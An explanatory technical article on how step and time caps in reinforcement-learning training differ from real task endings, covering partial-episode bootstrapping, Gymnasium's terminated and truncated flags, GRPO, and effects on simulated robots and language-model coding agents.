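# Episode truncation and step caps in training, and their effects on agent behavior

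## Episodes, rewards and why training attempts are capped

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use this method to teach simulated robots to walk and, increasingly, to turn language models into agents that repair software or search the web. An attempt is called an episode in textbooks and a rollout among language-model engineers. It usually has a cap, which stops it after a fixed number of steps, tokens or hours even if the task is unfinished.

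Developers might train a coding agent with a cap of 50 turns, and a customer might later give it 500. A turn is one output of the model, usually a command to run, together with the computer's reply. The agent may have learned to stop when the bug is gone and the tests pass, in which case it can use the extra 450 turns if it needs them. Or it may have learned to submit something by about turn 45, because work after turn 50 was never rewarded in training. These two habits can look much alike under the 50-turn cap, and training never continues past turn 50, where the difference would show.

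In a milder version of this case, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with a cap of 50 turns on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday chores in simulated apps. They then tested it with 100 turns and nearly twice the text allowance. The share of tasks completed rose from 79.5% to 83.2% on the ordinary test set, and from 54.6% to 66.1% on a harder one that includes apps absent from training. So the agent could use at least some of the extra allowance. The scores don't show whether it stopped at the right moments, and because both limits rose together, the gain may not be due to the extra turns alone.

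Reinforcement learning also doesn't always make an agent stop sooner. In *SWE-Master*, a 2026 report on coding agents, the model trained by reinforcement learning tended to use nearly all of its turn budget, with most attempts lasting 120 to 140 turns. The version trained only to imitate example solutions tended to submit earlier.

### States, returns and values

At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The rule it uses to choose is called its policy. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. After each action, the environment (whatever responds to the agent) supplies a new state and a number called the reward.

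The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, and the quantity that captures this is the return. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{i \ge 0} \gamma^{i}\, R_{t+1+i}$$

The first term, with $i = 0$, is $R_{t+1}$, the reward that follows the action at step $t$. The symbol $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.61 if it arrives 50 steps ahead and less than 0.01 if it arrives 500 steps ahead. A discount factor below 1 keeps an endless sum finite. If attempts have a fixed maximum length, the sum is finite anyway, so $\gamma$ can equal 1.

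The value function gives the return an agent can expect, on average, from a given state if it goes on following its current policy. No one hands the learner these values, so it has to estimate them, and waiting for the end of every attempt to do so is slow. Many algorithms take a shortcut, bootstrapping: they look at one real reward and fill in the rest with their own current estimate. The learning target for a state becomes

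$$R_{t+1} + \gamma\, \hat{v}(S_{t+1})$$

where $\hat{v}(S_{t+1})$ is the estimated value of the next state. If the reward is 0, the next state looks worth 0.6 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target is 0.594. When an attempt stops, the second term becomes awkward, because it should be zero if the task itself has ended (termination) and should not be if a cap has merely interrupted it (truncation).

### How a language-model agent works, and how GRPO scores it

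A language-model agent starts from a text, such as a bug report. The model writes an output that contains a command. The harness, the software around the model, runs the command and adds the result to the record. The model then reads the longer record and writes again. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole history at the start of a turn as the state and the complete output as the action.

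A coding agent's history shows only part of the state of its environment. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the full state includes every file and running process on the machine, most of which the agent never prints. Their agent can run shell commands, search and edit files, and issue a submit command, which ends the attempt. The task reward is 1 if the submitted patch passes the project's tests and 0 if it fails, with no intermediate reward.

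Stopping is therefore an action like any other, and an agent of this kind has no separate mechanism for judging when the work is done. At each turn it can submit, run another test or look at the code again, and training changes the probability of submitting in the same way that it changes the probability of the other actions.

Most current agent training relies on GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close relative of it. GRPO does without a learned value function. It runs a group of $n$ attempts at the same task, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and gives attempt $i$ the advantage

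$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

that is, its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations. Implementations often add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it never reaches zero. A positive advantage makes the attempt's outputs more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. As Golubev and colleagues describe it, this single number applies to every token the model wrote in the attempt, so a good diagnosis at turn 3 and a hasty submission at turn 48 receive the same credit.

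Two features of the formula matter for caps. GRPO has no estimate of what an unfinished attempt was worth, so whoever runs the training must assign a cut-off attempt some reward or leave it out. And a group in which all attempts score the same teaches nothing, since every advantage is zero. Pu and colleagues work out how often that happens. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of a group with both successes and failures is

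$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

For a hard task with a success rate of $p = 0.05$ per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 34% in a group of 8 attempts and 81% in a group of 32. The training run used groups of 32. With 90 training tasks, that comes to 2,880 attempts before each update of the model, and at that number the length of an attempt becomes a problem.

### What caps count, and what the agent can see

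The most familiar cap counts steps or turns. Some developers count tool calls instead, which is equivalent when each output contains one call. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes coding agents trained with a cap of 80 calls per attempt. Another kind of limit applies to the tokens (word fragments) in a single output, and it can cut the model off partway through its reasoning without ending the attempt. Pu and colleagues chose not to set a separate limit of this kind, reasoning that it would cut short the long attempts in which an agent recovers from an error.

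The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, also limits attempts. The record grows with every turn, so a full window ends the attempt unless the harness discards something. Without memory management, a web-research agent like Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* can overrun its window within 10 rounds, but managing memory can extend a single attempt past 50. The remaining limit is clock time. In *KLong* (2026), which trains agents for very long tasks, the reinforcement-learning run with the best average score is labeled "6H", apparently a six-hour limit.

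These limits usually apply together, and the first one reached ends the attempt. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) lists an evaluation with a 240,000-token window, 16,384 tokens per output and 200 rounds. The AppWorld training allows 32,000 tokens over 50 turns, an average of 640 tokens a turn, so an agent that writes at length will run out of tokens well before it runs out of turns. Describing the limit as "a 50-turn cap" can therefore be misleading about what ended an attempt.

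In classical environments, an agent generally cannot tell when it is approaching a cap. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the widely used Gymnasium library of training environments, notes that the agent does not know the time limit because its observations do not contain it. A language-model agent can reread its own history, so it can in principle count its turns and tool calls, and it can roughly estimate how much text has accumulated, at least until the harness starts deleting old material. The transcript contains little information about clock time unless the harness prints it.

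Ren and colleagues assume for their theory that the history includes any remaining budget, but in practice it often doesn't. Golubev and colleagues instruct the agent in the system prompt to submit when it is satisfied with its changes, but they don't give a number of turns. Other harnesses include hints about the limit. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) let a second model design small add-ons for a coding agent's harness, and some of these remind the agent to reserve steps for checking and submission.

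An agent can learn its step limit without being told. Pardo and colleagues observe that if the limit never varies, elapsed time is enough to work out how much time remains, and an agent could measure elapsed time itself. A model whose training attempts all end at turn 50 could therefore learn that limit from experience. What it learned would be correct throughout training but wrong if it were later allowed 500 turns.

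### Why developers cap attempts

Training attempts are capped mostly because of cost. With 2,880 attempts per update, a 50-turn cap allows at most 144,000 turns, while a 500-turn cap would allow 1.44 million. Few attempts would use all their turns, but training is already expensive. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) compares the training of two coding agents with 32 billion parameters each. One took 9,180 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, equivalent to running a single chip for a little over a year, and the other took 4,601.

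Later turns also use more computing resources than earlier ones. The chip holds a working memory of everything the model has read so far, and *WAR* (2026) explains that this memory grows with the length of the record. As it grows, fewer attempts fit on a chip at once, and the system may have to evict some and recompute them later.

Caps also reduce waiting by cutting off the longest attempts. In synchronous training, the simplest arrangement, the model cannot update until every attempt in the batch has finished. *Heddle* (2026) reports that the longest attempt took more than four times as long as the median one. In *TIDE*, Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) found that on mathematics and database-query tasks, idle chips accounted for 30% of the run time in the worst configuration.

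Waiting can also be reduced without shortening attempts. The system that Jacob and colleagues built lets idle chips start training on finished attempts while the slower ones continue, which speeds up the whole process by up to 1.36 times. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes an asynchronous set-up that avoids much of the waiting, and trains with a cap of 200 turns. Better engineering can therefore weaken waiting as a reason for low caps, but the compute used by the turns themselves will be harder to reduce.

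Caps also stop agents that would otherwise never stop. The Farama Foundation gives this as a main purpose of time limits, which keep an agent from wandering in circles. Language-model agents can get stuck too, and Golubev and colleagues found that their overlong attempts often came from an agent in a repetitive loop. But length is a poor test for loops. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) compares two modes of Google's Gemma model on the same workload. The agent averaged 18 turns with extended reasoning and 108.8 without it, where one attempt reached 786. A 50-turn cap would not affect the typical attempt with reasoning, but it would end that longest attempt more than 700 turns early, whether the agent was looping or making progress.

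The oldest argument for caps is that frequent resets put the agent in many different starting situations. Pardo and colleagues note that this can keep it from settling on a policy that works in only a small part of the possible states. The argument fits a simulated robot that earns reward at every step, because the agent learns something even from an interrupted attempt. It applies less well to a coding agent whose only reward comes at the end. A reset frees computing time for another task, but the interrupted attempt ends before it can earn any reward.

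### Typical caps in 2025 and 2026

Recent reports on coding and app-operating agents put the training cap somewhere between 40 and 200 turns.

| Work | Task | Cap in training |
|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues, first stage | Software repair | 40 turns, 65,000-token context |
| Golubev and colleagues, second stage | Software repair | 80 turns, 131,000-token context |
| Pu and colleagues | Everyday apps | 50 turns, 32,000 tokens |
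| Pu and colleagues | Software repair | 80 turns, 36,000 tokens |
| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | Software repair | 80 tool calls, 128,000-token context |
| *SWE-Universe* | Software repair | 200 turns, 128,000-token context |

Limits are often looser in evaluation than in training. The agents in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* get nearly double their training allowance on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks, with 150 calls and a 256,000-token window.

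The cap is usually a compromise with hardware limits, but Pu and colleagues first ran the untrained model and set the cap high enough to cover the attempts in which it solved hard tasks. This is sensible, but it ties the cap to solutions the model could already find. If a task needed 120 turns and the untrained model never solved it, the pilot would not have shown that the cap should allow for it.

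Developers can also raise the cap partway through training. When Golubev and colleagues doubled theirs from 40 turns to 80, attempts grew longer and the agent ended more of them itself with the submit command. Its success rate rose from 35.7% to 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, but changed little on two sets of newer problems, falling from 36.5% to 35.0% on one and rising from 31.2% to 31.7% on the other. They also changed the batch size and the mix of problems at the same time, so neither the gain nor the change in how often the agent chose to stop can be attributed to the longer cap alone.

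## Real endings and imposed cut-offs in classical reinforcement learning

An attempt can stop because the task is over or because someone outside the task stopped it. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) defines termination as an ending that depends on the state the agent has reached, usually success or failure. In theory, the agent then enters a state it never leaves, where it receives no reward. The paper defines truncation as an ending that depends on time, when an attempt that could have continued runs out of steps.

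That division holds in most cases but not all. The Farama Foundation counts a time limit as termination if it is part of the task, as the clock is in a football match. It also counts some endings unrelated to time as truncation, such as a robot stepping outside the area in which it can physically operate.

Whether a step limit counts as a real ending depends on whether the agent will face the same limit when it does the task for real. If a customer gives a coding agent only 50 turns, turn 50 is a real ending and training should treat it as one. If the customer allows 500 turns and the developers stopped at 50 to save money, turn 50 is a truncation. The two training runs could produce identical transcripts, so no program can determine the right treatment from the attempt alone, and the developers have to decide which task they are training for.

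Towers and colleagues give the example of a car that must complete a fixed number of laps. If the race really ends after the last lap, the car can cross the finish line on course for a wall, because the crash will never happen. If only training stops there, the agent should drive as though the race went on. It then earns somewhat less reward over those laps but stays on the track afterwards.

### The target for each kind of ending

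Pardo and colleagues work out which endings should remove the estimated future from the one-step learning target.

| What happens after the action | Target |
|---|---|
| The attempt continues | $R_{t+1} + \gamma\,\hat{v}(S_{t+1})$ |
| The task ends in success or failure | $R_{t+1}$ |
| The task's own time limit runs out | $R_{t+1}$ |
| A training cap cuts the attempt off | $R_{t+1} + \gamma\,\hat{v}(S_{t+1})$ |

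A training cap leaves the target the same as on an ordinary step, because the future the agent is supposed to care about continues after the data stop. Pardo and colleagues call this treatment partial-episode bootstrapping.

A task can have both kinds of limit. Suppose a robot will have exactly 1,000 steps to cover as much ground as possible, and its developers train it in stretches of 50. At step 50 the robot still has 950 steps to come, so the target keeps the estimate. At step 1,000 nothing follows, so the target drops it:

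$$y_{50} = R_{50} + \gamma\,\hat{v}(S_{50},\, 950) \qquad\qquad y_{1000} = R_{1000}$$

The second number in $\hat{v}$ is the number of steps remaining. The estimate depends on it because the same position is worth more with 950 steps left than with 10. A time-aware agent, one that knows how many steps remain, can also act differently near the end. Under a 50-step cap, training reaches step 1,000 only if some attempts start late, for instance at step 960 with the clock set to match. Those attempts reach the real ending after 40 steps, before the cap applies.

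### What the wrong target does to the estimates

Constant rewards make the size of the error easy to see. An agent that receives 1 at every step indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.99, has a true value of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. If a cap stops the attempt after 50 steps, the discounted rewards add up to

$$\frac{1-0.99^{50}}{1-0.99} \approx 39.5$$

The other 60.5 lies beyond the cap. Bootstrapping restores it by adding the value of the last state, discounted over 50 steps:

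$$39.5 + 0.99^{50} \times 100 \approx 39.5 + 60.5 = 100$$

The shortfall grows as the cap approaches. The remaining discounted rewards total 9.6 with 10 steps left and 1 at the last step, although the true value is 100 throughout. An agent that can't observe how many steps remain has a single value estimate, which averages these conflicting targets. With the one-step target, one update in 50 omits future rewards, and the estimate settles where $v = 1 + 0.99 \times \tfrac{49}{50} \times v$, which is about 33.6.

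This error lowers the estimated value of continuing but not of real endings, so it can change which option the agent chooses. Lowering the value of every option equally would do no harm, since the agent only compares options. If the agent could take a single reward of 50 and end the task, it would decline under the correct estimate but accept under the estimate of 33.6.

When every step carries a penalty, the error has the opposite sign. Treating an imposed cut-off as a real ending leaves out the penalties that would have followed, so the estimate is too high.

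Developers can also shrink the error by letting attempts run longer. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends attempts past their nominal limit until the missing rewards cannot exceed a chosen tolerance. If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$, the part missing after $k$ extra steps is at most $r_{\max}\,\gamma^{k}/(1-\gamma)$. In the example above, reducing this bound to 1, or 1% of the true value, takes 459 extra steps. That is more than nine times the length of the original 50-step attempt, and it uses the computation that the cap was meant to save.

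### Training on short attempts and testing on long ones

Pardo and colleagues first tried partial-episode bootstrapping on a small grid with two goals, a top-right corner with a reward of 50 and a bottom-left corner with a reward of 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, and staying put gives 0. Each episode starts in a random cell and stops after 3 steps. The agent learns a table of values by Q-learning, which updates the estimate for each action from the best estimate at the next cell.

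If the agent treats the cap as a real ending, one update in three leaves out the future, because one step in three is the last. Away from the goals, a cell's value is then only about two-thirds of its best neighbor's, minus the cost of the move. With bootstrapping at the cap, the value fades far more slowly. Their update rules give these values for cells at different distances from the larger goal:

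| Moves to the larger goal | Cap treated as an ending | Bootstrapping at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 44.6 |

In a cell next to the smaller goal, stepping in yields 20 minus 1, or 19. If the larger goal, worth 50, is four moves away, an agent that treats the cap as an ending values the longer route at 12.0 and takes the smaller goal. With bootstrapping, the agent values that route at 44.6 and heads for the larger goal. Pardo and colleagues likewise observed that the standard agent always went for the closest goal and the bootstrapping agent for the most rewarding one.

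No training attempt lasted more than three moves, so the agent never completed a four-move route in training. It learned the route from overlapping fragments, because each cell's value is calculated using its neighbor's.

Pardo and colleagues ran a harder test with two simulated robots. Hopper has one leg and must hop forward without falling, and Walker is a two-legged version of the same problem. They trained both with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a popular algorithm that learns a value function alongside the policy. Training attempts stopped after 300 steps, but test attempts could run for a million. The agents that bootstrapped at the cap clearly outperformed the standard ones. They also trained standard agents with the usual limit of 1,000 steps, and concluded that short attempts are sufficient if bootstrapping continues at the cap.

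These tests scored agents by the discounted sum of rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steady rewards, the first 500 steps make up more than 99% of that sum, so the score barely reflects endurance. A Hopper agent trained on attempts of just 200 steps provides better evidence, because it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time.

Their third task has no natural ending. The agent steers a ball that pushes a cube to a target. It earns a reward of 1 when the cube arrives, and the target then jumps to a new random place. Training attempts lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, while tests lasted 1,000. The bootstrapping agent reached far more targets than the standard one. An agent trained to count no reward after step 50 gains little from positioning the ball well after the first delivery, but over 1,000 steps the ball's position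 affects how soon the next delivery can start.

In these experiments, a short training cap did not produce short-sighted behavior, but the tasks were repetitive. A robot's thousandth hop resembles its tenth, so the values it learned inside the cap still apply outside it. A coding agent at turn 200 of a difficult repair, however, may be in a situation unlike anything it met before turn 50.

### The experience-replay dispute

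Many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, warned that a large buffer can seriously slow learning. Pardo and colleagues suspected that mishandled time limits caused this. As an agent changes, it reaches the cap in different states, but the buffer still supplies old cut-offs labeled as endings.

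They repeated one of the experiments with 30 random seeds, using a grid maze with a penalty of 1 per step and a cap of 200 steps. Performance got worse quickly as the buffer grew, just as Zhang and Sutton had reported. When the agent kept bootstrapping at the cap, it learned much faster and buffer size made almost no difference.

Zhang and Sutton accepted the correction. In their revised paper, they thank Pardo's group, bootstrap at the cap, and use caps so long (5,000 steps for the grid) that attempts rarely reach them. Time limits seem to explain most of the original result in the maze, but large buffers still hurt learning after the correction. With a table of values, the agent learned the grid fastest with a buffer of 100 steps. With a neural network, it failed to find the best solution when the buffer held 100,000 steps or a million. Zhang and Sutton attribute this to delay, because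 a new and possibly important experience takes longer to be replayed from a large buffer.

### One flag for two endings

Pardo and colleagues published their analysis in 2018, and a good deal of widely used code went on making the mistake for years. One reason was the way the standard library reported endings. In OpenAI's Gym, the forerunner of Gymnasium, each step returned four values:

```
obs, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
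```

The `done` flag was true whenever the environment needed a reset, whatever the reason. The `TimeLimit.truncated` entry in `info` showed whether a time limit was responsible, but programmers had to know it existed. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) described the distinction as absent from the Gym interface altogether. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a well-known algorithm that learns action values with a neural network) and found that only one handled truncation correctly.

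Library developers had started to fix the problem by then. According to its *Changelog*, the training library Stable-Baselines3 began handling time limits properly in July 2021 for algorithms that reuse old data, and in January 2022 for algorithms that learn from fresh data, such as PPO.

Gym changed the interface itself in version 0.26, and every version of Gymnasium has kept the change. A step now returns five values:

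```
obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
```

The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the incorrect and correct ways to compute the value target:

```
# incorrect
vf_target = rew + gamma * (1 - done) * vf_next_state

# correct
vf_target = rew + gamma * (1 - terminated) * vf_next_state
```

The factor `(1 - terminated)` is 0 after a real ending and 1 otherwise, so it removes the estimated future reward only when the task itself is over.

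Programs written for four values fail when they receive five, and Gym's maintainers preferred that failure. They had considered hiding the extra information inside `done`, or returning a discount factor instead, as Google's TensorFlow Agents library does. With either option, old code could have kept running with the mistake in it, and nothing would have prompted anyone to fix it. The maintainers also objected that a discount factor belongs to the learning algorithm, while Gym supplies only environments.

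Gymnasium's standard time-limit wrapper always reports truncation when the limit is reached, because it can't detect whether the limit is part of the task. If a task is defined to last 1,000 steps, developers have to signal termination at step 1,000 themselves. The Farama Foundation adds that the agent's observations must then include the time remaining.

A training loop has to reset the environment after either kind of ending, so the Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* shows how to recombine the two signals with `done = terminated or truncated`. Using this `done` in the value target brings back the original bug.

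Parallel training can cause another error, because developers often run many copies of an environment at once, and each copy can restart automatically when its attempt ends. Towers (2025) explains in *Deep Dive* that one of Gymnasium's restart modes returns the first observation of the new attempt and puts the last observation of the old one in a separate field called `final_obs`. Code that overlooks this field will bootstrap from the wrong observation, adding the value of the new attempt's starting state instead of the value of the state where the agent stopped. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a newer library, also returns both flags and preserves the final observation for bootstrapping.

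Algorithms that combine rewards over several steps must also keep the next attempt's rewards out of the current attempt's sum. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of GPU routines for these calculations, therefore stops the running sum at both terminations and truncations. It adds the estimated value of continuing only after a truncation. It treats the end of a batch of data separately, because the attempt is still going and only data collection has paused.

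### How much difference it makes

In the largest comparison, special handling of time limits had no visible effect on scores. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) tested the effects of some 50 design choices, including this one, on performance by training more than 250,000 agents on five simulated-robot tasks, such as Hopper and Walker. The researchers attributed the result to the length of the limit, which was 1,000 steps in every task, and advised developers not to bother with special handling when limits are that long.

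Arithmetic partly supports them. For the agent that earns 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99 and always survives to the cap, a return that stops at the cap misses 78% of the true value, averaged over the steps of an attempt, if the cap is 50 steps, 31% if it is 300, and 10% if it is 1,000. Stronger discounting shrinks the error further, to below 1% for a 1,000-step cap with a discount factor of 0.9. If attempts usually end by themselves before the cap, the cap hardly changes the average.

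Rudin and colleagues did find an effect at the same length of 1,000 steps. They trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots in parallel, with attempts of up to 20 seconds at 50 decisions a second. Bootstrapping at the time limit raised total reward by roughly 10% to 20% on both flat and rough ground and greatly reduced the error of the value estimates. The robots could still learn to walk without this bootstrapping.

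The two studies tested different things. Andrychowicz and colleagues set the advantage of the last step to zero, which keeps a misleading signal out of that step but doesn't add the missing future value. Their result therefore provides little evidence about partial-episode bootstrapping. Their scoring may also have mattered, because it favored agents that learn quickly, and early in training a robot that still falls over seldom reaches step 1,000. Pardo and colleagues point out that agents in such tasks hit the time limit more often as they improve. An error that is negligible at the start of training can therefore become significant once the agent learns to survive.

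Rudin and colleagues also collected data in a way that made the problem hard to avoid. They looked through several implementations and concluded that many avoid it by assuming that attempts never time out, or time out only on the last step of a batch. Their own robots each contributed 24 steps to a batch, so a single attempt stretched over dozens of batches and a timeout could occur at any step within a batch.

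Robotics researchers were still dealing with the error in 2026. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) lists mishandled timeouts among three reasons why soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer, had lagged behind PPO in large robot simulations. PPO discards each batch after using it, so it can compute the value of the final state once. The correction is harder with a replay buffer, which may supply the same cut-off step thousands of updates later, when both the policy and the value estimates have changed. The researchers therefore store the final state itself and recompute its value each time the step is sampled. With this and their other changes, soft actor-critic matched PPO across seven robots, but they did not test the timeout correction separately, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

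On this evidence, the correction is worth making even under long caps, since it takes almost no extra work once the code tracks the two endings separately. Leaving it out can change which behavior the agent learns when the cap is 50 steps, discounting is weak, and attempts regularly hit the limit.

### When the value estimate is poor

Bootstrapping replaces missing rewards with a prediction, which can be wrong. Let $v$ be the true value of the last state before the cut-off and $\hat{v}$ the estimate. For a state $k$ steps earlier, the return with bootstrapping is off by $\gamma^{k}(\hat{v} - v)$. Without bootstrapping, it is off by $-\gamma^{k}v$, the same error that an estimate of zero would give. Bootstrapping therefore reduces the error whenever $\hat{v}$ is closer to $v$ than zero is.

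In the example with a true value of 100, any estimate between 0 and 200 passes that test. An estimate of 60 raises the 50-step return from 39.5 to 75.8, which is still too low but much closer to 100. An estimate of 250 raises it to 190.8, which is further from 100 than the uncorrected return. Such errors can persist for a while, because each estimate becomes part of the target for the states before it.

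More training usually improves the estimates, but only for states the agent visits. Pardo and colleagues warn that short attempts from a fixed starting point may never reach large parts of the task, and recommend varying the starting states widely. In the grid with 3-step attempts, the agent could learn long routes because attempts began all over the grid.

If the robot with 1,000 real steps and a 50-step cap starts every attempt at step 0, it never acts with 950 steps or fewer remaining. The target has the correct form, but its most important term, $\hat{v}(S_{50}, 950)$, is a guess that no reward ever corrects. That guess feeds into the estimates for all 50 steps before it.

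A coding agent would be harder to start midway through a task than a simulated robot, because each late start requires a half-finished repair with its files and running processes in place. GRPO has no value estimate to add in any case.

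## How a time limit changes the best policy

When a time limit is a real part of the task, the best action depends on the time left as well as on the situation. A football team that is a goal down with two minutes left should send its defenders forward, but the same move would be reckless in the first half, even if the score and the players' positions were identical. An agent that can't see the clock has to treat the two moments alike.

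### Planning backward from the deadline

Dynamic programming, a mathematical method for planning sequences of decisions, solves a time-limited task by starting at the end. Let $v_k(s)$ be the highest total reward an agent can expect from state $s$ with $k$ steps left. With no steps left the value is zero, and each longer horizon builds on the one before it:

$$v_k(s) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,R + v_{k-1}(s')\,\big], \qquad v_0(s) = 0$$

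Here $a$ is the action, $R$ is the reward that follows and $s'$ is the next state. The calculation finds the best action with one step left, uses those values to find the best action with two steps left, and so on up to the limit. The best action in a given state can change with $k$, the number of steps left. In a task with no time limit and ordinary discounting, the agent always has infinitely many steps left, so the state alone determines the best action.

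In *Learning a Decision Rule for Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines*, Hansen and Cohen (1992) applied this kind of reasoning to a scheduler that checks whether a task will finish on time. The scheduler can abandon a task that can't succeed, so giving up early can be the correct response to a real limit.

An ordinary learning algorithm can handle a deadline if the state includes the time, but Harada (1997) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with Time* that this is inefficient because it ignores what is already known about the environment. For example, if a move has the same effect at any time, observing it once can improve the estimates for every amount of remaining time. *A Learning Rate Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Finite-Horizon* defined a version of Q-learning for time-limited tasks.

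Pardo and colleagues found, two decades after Harada's work, that reinforcement learning researchers had largely overlooked how a time limit changes the best policy, even in popular benchmarks. They propose giving the agent the remaining time as an additional input. They also allow rewards and the effects of actions to change over time, so the agent can't use one move to learn about many different times.

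### The Last Moment problem

Their simplest example has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. Once in B, it can't leave, and it loses 1 at every step until the attempt ends. If the agent jumps with $k$ steps left, it gains 1 and then loses 1 on each of the remaining $k-1$ steps, for a total of $2-k$. Jumping on the last step therefore gives 1, jumping one step earlier gives 0, and jumping on the first step of a ten-step attempt gives −8, the worst possible total.

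An agent with a clock can wait in A and jump on the last step. Every step in A looks the same to an agent without a clock, so it must follow the same rule at each one. Pardo and colleagues say the best such rule is to stay in A forever, which earns nothing. That is correct for limits of three steps or more. With a limit of two, an agent that jumps with probability 0.5 at each step in A earns 0.25 on average, still far below the 1 it could earn with a clock.

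An agent that can't tell how much time is left faces state aliasing, which means that two situations calling for different actions look identical to it. The time limit seems to be a random event that sometimes ends the attempt, and how often this seems to happen in a given state depends on what the agent does. If the limit is $T$ steps, an agent that never leaves its starting state would see the attempt end there on one step in $T$, while an agent that always moved away at once would never see an attempt end there. The agent's estimate of how likely the attempt is to end in a state therefore changes whenever its behavior does, which makes learning unstable.

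In one task, agents had to balance a pole for up to 1,000 steps. The agent that could observe the time learned that the expected return falls as time runs out, while the agent without this information slowly learned a single average value for the return.

### A goal that is out of reach

In the two-goal grid, each move carries a penalty of 1 and staying put carries none. If the three-step limit is part of the task, the best policy depends on how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues gave the time-aware agent a separate table of values for each step, and it learned to go to the closest goal if it had enough time and otherwise to stay put. The agent that couldn't observe the time left headed for the closest goal even when it couldn't get there before the limit.

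When the agent is four moves from the larger goal with three steps left, it cannot reach the goal in time. It should stay where it is, so the correct value is 0. An agent that cannot observe the time remaining estimates the value as 12.0. If it starts walking, it receives the movement penalty three times and no reward.

A policy based on position alone would be good enough here. An agent that starts within three moves of a goal can walk straight there in time, and one that starts farther away should never move. The error comes from the learning algorithm, which on two steps out of three copies value from a neighboring cell regardless of whether any time remains to collect it. The value therefore spreads to cells from which the goal cannot be reached in time.

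Methods that learn from complete returns, such as GRPO, don't have this leak, because an attempt that never reaches a goal gets no reward. But they still fail on the Last Moment problem if the agent can't see how much time is left, because no policy based on the state alone is good enough there.

### The queue of cars

A deadline can also change how much risk an agent should take. In another example from Pardo and colleagues, the agent drives a car stuck in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. At each step, staying in the queue gives it a 50% chance of moving up one slot, while overtaking gives it an 80% chance of moving up one slot and a 10% chance of a collision that ends the attempt. The agent earns a reward of 1 only for reaching the exit.

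We can calculate the chance of success for each choice near the exit by backward planning. For the figures below, we assume that the car stays in place in the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts and that the agent acts optimally afterwards.

| Slots to the exit | Steps left | Stay in the queue now | Overtake now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 90% | 88% |
| 1 | 3 | 95% | 89% |
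| 2 | 2 | 40% | 64% |
| 2 | 3 | 77% | 78% |
| 2 | 4 | 87% | 84% |

An agent one slot from the exit should overtake only on the last step. An agent two slots away should start overtaking when three steps remain. At the start of the queue, with exactly nine steps to move nine slots, an agent that overtakes every time succeeds in 13% of attempts, compared with 0.2% for one that stays in the queue. With unlimited time, an agent that stays in the queue always reaches the exit eventually, while one that keeps overtaking crashes in about 65% of attempts.

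The time-aware agent learned to adjust its risk-taking to the time left and its distance from the exit. Agents that cannot observe the time left can only take a fixed level of risk at each position, and the ones tested settled on different poor compromises depending on the random seed. A coding agent that skips a final check to submit on turn 49 of 50 is similarly taking more risk because little time is left. This may be a good choice if the customer will really stop it at turn 50.

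### The photo finish

Pardo and colleagues found an unplanned example in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained it with a limit of 300 time steps and gave it the remaining time as an input. It learned to hop forward normally, then throw itself forward just before the limit. The dive gains some distance, and the fall doesn't reduce its reward because the episode ends before the robot lands.

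If the simulation continued, the diving robot would fall and the attempt would end. Its policy is right for 300 steps but useless for hopping indefinitely. The agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping on 200-step attempts kept going for a million steps. Its cap was shorter than the diving robot's, but it wasn't trained to treat the cap as the end.

Developers would have to test the robot past the 300-step training limit to see the problem. Over 300 steps, a robot that dives at the end scores higher than one that keeps hopping in balance, so developers comparing them at that length would choose the one that falls. The two robots could also behave alike for most of those steps, because the dive affects only the end of the attempt.

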